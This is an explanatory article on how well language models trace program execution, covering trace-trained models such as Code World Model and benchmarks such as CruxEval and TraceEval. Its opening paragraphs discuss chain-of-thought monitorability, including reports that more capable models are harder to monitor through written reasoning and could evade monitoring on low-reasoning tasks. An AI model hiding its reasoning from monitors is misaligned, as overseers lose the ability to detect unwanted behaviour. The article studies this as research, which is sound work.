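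Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better text prediction and some changes in network design improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". According to OpenAI, the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. METR's results come from models released in 2025, so a task that required written reasoning then may not require it now.

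### Using a trace to check a model

If the answer matters most, the safest approach is to check it directly, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommend. A program can easily confirm that a sorted list is in order and contains the original items. This avoids the risk that a convincing explanation will make a wrong answer seem right. In a study that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who couldn't check an answer themselves trusted it more when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it, whether the answer was right or wrong.

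The steps also matter when, for example, someone wants to know whether a model followed a required procedure. A checker should then compare every step with the original problem, since a trace can be internally consistent and still use the wrong quantities. The checker should also be tested on runs as long as those it will check in practice, because one that is reliable on short problems may not be reliable on longer ones.

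Reading a trace can still help predict or detect what a model does. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), some models predicted how others would behave. Their predictions improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points when they could also read an explanation from the model they were predicting, and the conclusion was the same when they read its chain of thought instead. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

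Someone looking for unwanted behaviour should therefore take suspicious steps in a trace seriously. A trace without such steps is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if the model could have done the task without writing anything.

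## Models trained on execution traces, and tests on real programs

The small models in the maze and school mathematics experiments learned to write traces of a single procedure. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere have trained larger models on recordings of millions of different programs running, on a much bigger scale than TracePile. This training makes models much better at predicting what a program will do, but has done little to improve their ability to write programs.

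### Rewriting the current state

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on runs of about 300,000 Python functions, with an average of six inputs each. The versions differed in what they wrote:

- only the output
- every variable at every line, as in the scratchpads of Nye and colleagues
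- only the variables that changed
- a single current state, which replaces the previous one in the next prompt

The last format resembles MAKER's in that the model isn't given its earlier steps, so the state has to contain everything the next step needs. If a loop goes through the letters a, b, a and the state records only that the current letter is "a", the model can't distinguish the first pass from the last. The researchers solved this by adding a count of the passes to the state.

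They then tested long runs of three programs. One follows the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. The program repeats this until it reaches 1 and returns the number of rounds. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the answer is 8. The others were a four-bit binary counter and a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers. The table shows how many inputs each version got right:

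| What the model writes | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Every variable at every line | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Changed variables only | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Current state, rewritten each time | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

With the input 3,038, the current-state model made 619 correct predictions in a row on Collatz and 14,055 on the binary counter. A model with the same risk of error at every step would need a step accuracy of about 99.995% to have an even chance of completing the longer run. But the counter run is less varied than the Collatz run, because a four-bit counter has only 16 patterns, which keep repeating. The models could take in only 8,192 tokens, so a complete written history of the longest runs would not have fit.

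On short programs, rewriting the current state was less accurate than the other ways of tracing. CruxEval tests whether a model can predict what each of 800 Python functions, 3 to 13 lines long, returns. The version that wrote only the output scored 49.3%, compared with 73.3% for the one that rewrote the current state, 78.7% for the one that wrote every variable, and 79.7% for the one that wrote only the changes. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute the current-state model's lower score relative to the other tracing models mainly to string indexing. To find the seventh character of a string, it has to count from the beginning each time, whereas a model that has access to its previous step can continue from the sixth.

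The compounding formula fits the current-state model well here. The model got 96.3% of single steps right and its correct runs averaged 8.3 lines, so the formula predicts a score of 73% (0.963^8.3).

The researchers also trained a version that could jump up to ten lines ahead and chose the jump it was most confident about. On Collatz, it again got 8 out of 9 inputs right, using 39% of the steps. On the binary counter, it got only one input right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which jumps were safe.

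### Meta's Code World Model

In September 2025, Meta released Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes how the team trained it on traces. They first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which were traces and records of software agents at work. The traces came from more than 120 million Python functions, along with contest solutions and the automated tests of over 21,000 code repositories. Another language model rewrote about 75 million runs in plain English, and the team kept only those that ended with the correct output.

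In the main format, the model writes both the line it executes and the resulting variables. For a function that adds 1 to its input, called with 3, the trace looks roughly like this, with dots for an unchanged value:

| Line | Variables or result |
|---|---|
| def f(x) | x: 3 |
| y = x + 1 | x: .., y: 4 |
| return y | returns 4 |

To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller models with eight billion parameters. Adding Python traces raised the score on CruxEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had similarly found that adding their best trace format to ordinary code training raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, only from 56.7% to 58.5%.

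On CruxEval, the full model correctly predicted an average of 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the lines in a trace, but only 88.0% of the final outputs. The state and line averages give partial credit, so they are higher than whole-trace accuracy would be.

The final model predicted CruxEval outputs more accurately when it reasoned in ordinary language (94.3% correct) than when it wrote a strict trace (87.7%), though the traces were much shorter, averaging 497 tokens instead of 1,164. Before reinforcement learning, traces were more accurate, at 87.3% compared with 83.3% for ordinary-language reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the model's reasoning in words but barely changed the accuracy of its traces.

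### Where its traces go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the model's failures at predicting the output of CruxEval and HumanEval programs. On HumanEval, the trace hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens in 4.1% of runs, which accounted for nearly half of the failures. This was rare on CruxEval, where strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong ones.

Rahmani tested chains of simple functions, each applied to the previous one's result, to separate the difficulty of strings from other difficulties. With numbers, lists, sets and other non-string data, the model got all 70 chains of five functions right. With strings, it got 75% of the chains of two right and 25% of the chains of five. Its average accuracy on individual string functions was 95.3%, so if errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the chains of five right (0.953^5).

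Rahmani attributes this to the way models divide text into tokens. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but in "a-.-.b" the token boundaries fall elsewhere, so a model that has to split the string at "-." has no matching token to look for. This explanation is plausible, but a proper test would need a comparable model that reads single characters. Rahmani did rewrite the failed programs to show more intermediate values, sometimes handling strings one character at a time, and the CruxEval score rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. This method retried only the failures, so the score couldn't fall, and the gain on the string chains was just 3 to 5 points.

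Longer runs had a different problem. In another test, each line of a program rearranges the values of several variables. In one example, the variables start as a = 6, b = 6 and c = 8:

| | Line | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and model | a, b, c = b, c, a | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Program's next line | a, b, c = b, a, c | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Model's next line | a, b, c = c, a, b | 6 | 6 | 8 |

With five variables, the model's accuracy collapsed on programs of more than 64 lines, mostly because it wrote a line that wasn't the next one in the program and then updated the variables correctly for that line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, so that the model only had to update the variables, it got 90% of the 128-line programs right. That implies an accuracy of about 99.9% per step, if an error always lasts until the end.

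Code World Model had trouble finding its place among many similar lines. Line numbers, which L0-Bench uses, might help with this. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini had the opposite weakness. It usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board.

Recording fewer states would help with the length problem. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained models to respond to the commands of a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its variables. The model can skip over a function call or go straight to a chosen line, and outputs only the state at that point. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main commands. It got 83.2% of CruxEval outputs right, compared with 87.7% for Code World Model with full traces.

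### Choosing and repairing solutions

A model that can predict a program's output can test its own code without running it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) trained several models to do this, first on English descriptions of recorded program runs and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. Training on the descriptions alone raised the CruxEval score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.5% to 75.5%. After both stages, a version of Code World Model correctly predicted the output of its own contest solutions 80.2% of the time on one problem set, compared with 57.7% for the released version.

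Contest problems usually come with a few sample inputs and their expected outputs. In the simplest method, the model writes several solutions, simulates each one on the samples, and submits the one that passes the most samples in its simulation. The researchers report an improvement of 2 to 8 percentage points over submitting a single solution, although they give the maximum as 5.5 in their introduction.

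In the repair method, the model writes one solution, simulates it and compares the predicted outputs with the expected ones. It then either submits the solution or rewrites it, up to ten versions in all. The table shows the share of problems solved by Code World Model:

| Version | CodeContests (282 problems) | LiveCodeBench (287 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| Further training on contest problems | 60.8% | 61.0% |
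| Repair with simulated runs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Repair with real runs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Simulation added 2.4 and 1.3 points beyond further training, about half as much as running the code did. This benefit is small, and the comparison slightly overstates it because the repair method allows several attempts. On CodeContests, repair turned 10.4% of the solutions from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong.

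Maimon and colleagues found that without this training, the repair method lowered scores on CodeContests, by 4.8 points for the released Code World Model and 10.6 for Qwen3-32B. These models often predicted the wrong output and ignored the feedback. Running the code is still better where possible, so simulation is mainly of interest for programs that are slow, incomplete or hard to set up.

### Exact output and exact state

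In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark of 400 cases that covers both the output of a run and the state along the way. Each case has a program, a short input and a long one, and the model has to predict four things without running any code:

- the output for the short input
- the output for the long input
- the values of several variables at a fixed point inside a loop, on the long input
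- the values of the same variables just after the loop ends

One contest program reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps two numbers, called u and v here, and a total. After a "0", u becomes 1 and v becomes the sum of the old u and v. After a "1", u takes the old value of v, and v becomes the old u plus 1. The program then adds v to the total. On the short input, 00110, the run is:

| Character read | u | v | Total |
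|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The long input repeats "01" 501 times, and the output is 251,502. A model could work this out without tracing all 1,002 steps. The value of v is 2 after every "1" and 0, 2, 4, ..., 1,000 after successive "0"s, so the total is 501 × 2 + 250,500 = 251,502. A similar formula gives the total of 63,250 at the point inside the loop. Correct answers on this benchmark, including those about the state, therefore don't show that a model traced the program faithfully, because it could have used a good shortcut.

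The researchers tested four models, three of them both with a high level of reasoning and with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The table counts missing answers as wrong:

| Model and reasoning | Output, short input | Output, long input | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
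| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning greatly improved scores, but even with it, every model did worse on the state than on the output of the same long run. GLM-5.3's score on the state after the loop was about half its score on the output. In the example above, the state after the loop includes the total, which is also the output, so a model has to get that number and other values right. For many programs, the output may also be easier to guess or to find with a formula. The state questions also add checkpoint lines to the program and require a strict answer format. The gap shows that output scores overestimate how accurately models track the state, but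 its size partly reflects how the questions were asked.

Across 2,397 pairs of answers to the same Python program, 528 went from right to wrong when the input got longer, while 147 went from wrong to right. But a longer input also changes the numbers involved and the branches the program takes. In a comparison across programs that adjusted for the model, the type of question and the size of the state, Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval included no effect. The number of steps alone is therefore a weak predictor of which programs models will get wrong.

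### Supplying an invariant

An invariant is a statement that stays true throughout a loop. In bubble sort, for example, the k largest numbers are in their final places after k passes. A model that knows a useful invariant may be able to work out the result in fewer steps.

Chen and colleagues tried this in a pilot with 12 difficult programs and GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning. They gave the model one checked fact about each program, such as a recurrence, and tested it on each program three times with the fact and three times without. When the model gave only the output, it got 26 of 36 answers right with the fact and 24 without it. When it also explained its work, it got 24 right either way. In some responses, the model stated the fact correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic, tracking the state or copying. Twelve programs are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the failures show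 that a model can have the right idea and still carry it out badly, as it can with the Tower of Hanoi algorithm.

### The hardest traces in TraceEval

TraceEval tests whether a model can predict the whole execution trace of each of 1,050 programs in 14 languages. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, without tools, predicted only 5.6% of the traces exactly.

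The files came from public code collections. A language model added 15 to 25 points to each file where the program prints an event, such as a branch taken or a new value. The model was told to make some of these events hard to predict. One suggested condition is that the median of a list exceeds the mean by more than the standard deviation, which is impossible. A trace could have up to 300 lines.

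The figure of 5.6% also depends heavily on how Gupta and colleagues chose the programs. From about 94,000 candidates, they removed those that needed external packages or had unpredictable output. They then tested gpt-oss-20b, at two levels of reasoning, and Gemma-3-27B on the rest. They discarded programs on which all of these scored below 5% on a measure of partial credit, and kept the 75 hardest remaining programs in each language, meaning those on which the best score was lowest.

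Suppose a model can trace 600 out of 1,000 programs perfectly. If researchers keep only the 75 on which similar models did worst, most of these will come from the 400 it can't trace, and it might score 5% instead of 60%. The real candidate programs were probably harder than in this example, and the researchers don't report Claude's score on a random sample, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is even stronger for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma, because the researchers picked programs on which these two models had failed. Their exact scores of 1.4% or less therefore can't be fairly compared with Claude's.

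Claude did better on partial credit, with 30.8%. This measure compares pairs of neighbouring lines. If the true trace is A B C D and the model writes A B C E, two of the three pairs match and the score is 67%, while the exact score is zero.

Training on similar traces helped here as well. A three-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens of traces scored 13.6% on partial credit, compared with 9.5% for Gemma and 0.4% for a version trained on ordinary code. Part of this gain must come from learning the unusual format. With traces included in a larger training mix, the partial-credit score rose from 0.8% to 12.1%, but the HumanEval score fell slightly, from 42.7% to 40.2%.

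### Textbook routines and real software

The October 2026 benchmark includes 30 textbook algorithms, among them sorting and string routines, as well as contest programs and one routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for graphs. These scores combine all four questions, for the models with high reasoning:

| Model | Textbook algorithms | Python contest programs | NetworkX routine |
|---|---|---|---|
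| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 80.7% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.3% | 65.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.7% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.0% | 43.4% | 0% |

Textbook algorithms weren't consistently easier than contest programs, so familiarity gave no clear advantage, although the inputs also differed. The NetworkX routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, and its code has far more branches than any of the textbook programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's six correct answers were all outputs. The test included only one library routine, so this result can't show how models do on library code in general, or which feature of the routine makes it hard for them.

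The difference between predicting output and tracking state should matter for sorting too, especially with short lists, whose final order is easy to see. Rewriting the current state also suits textbook routines, since most are loops. But the three programs Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used for their long runs have only a few variables to track, while sorting requires tracking the whole list. In L0-Bench, even GPT-4o made more mistakes as lists got longer.

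The tokenization problem is likely to affect string matchers such as Knuth–Morris–Pratt when the text appears as an ordinary word. Writing each letter separately with its position, as Zheng and colleagues did, should avoid much of it. Other string errors involve Python's own functions, such as the one that checks for title case, and don't apply to a textbook matcher. Code World Model wrote the wrong next line in long lists of near-identical instructions. This mistake is less likely in bubble sort, which has only a handful of different lines. The TraceEval score depends the most on the particular test, because its programs come from many languages and contain events added to make the trace hard to predict.
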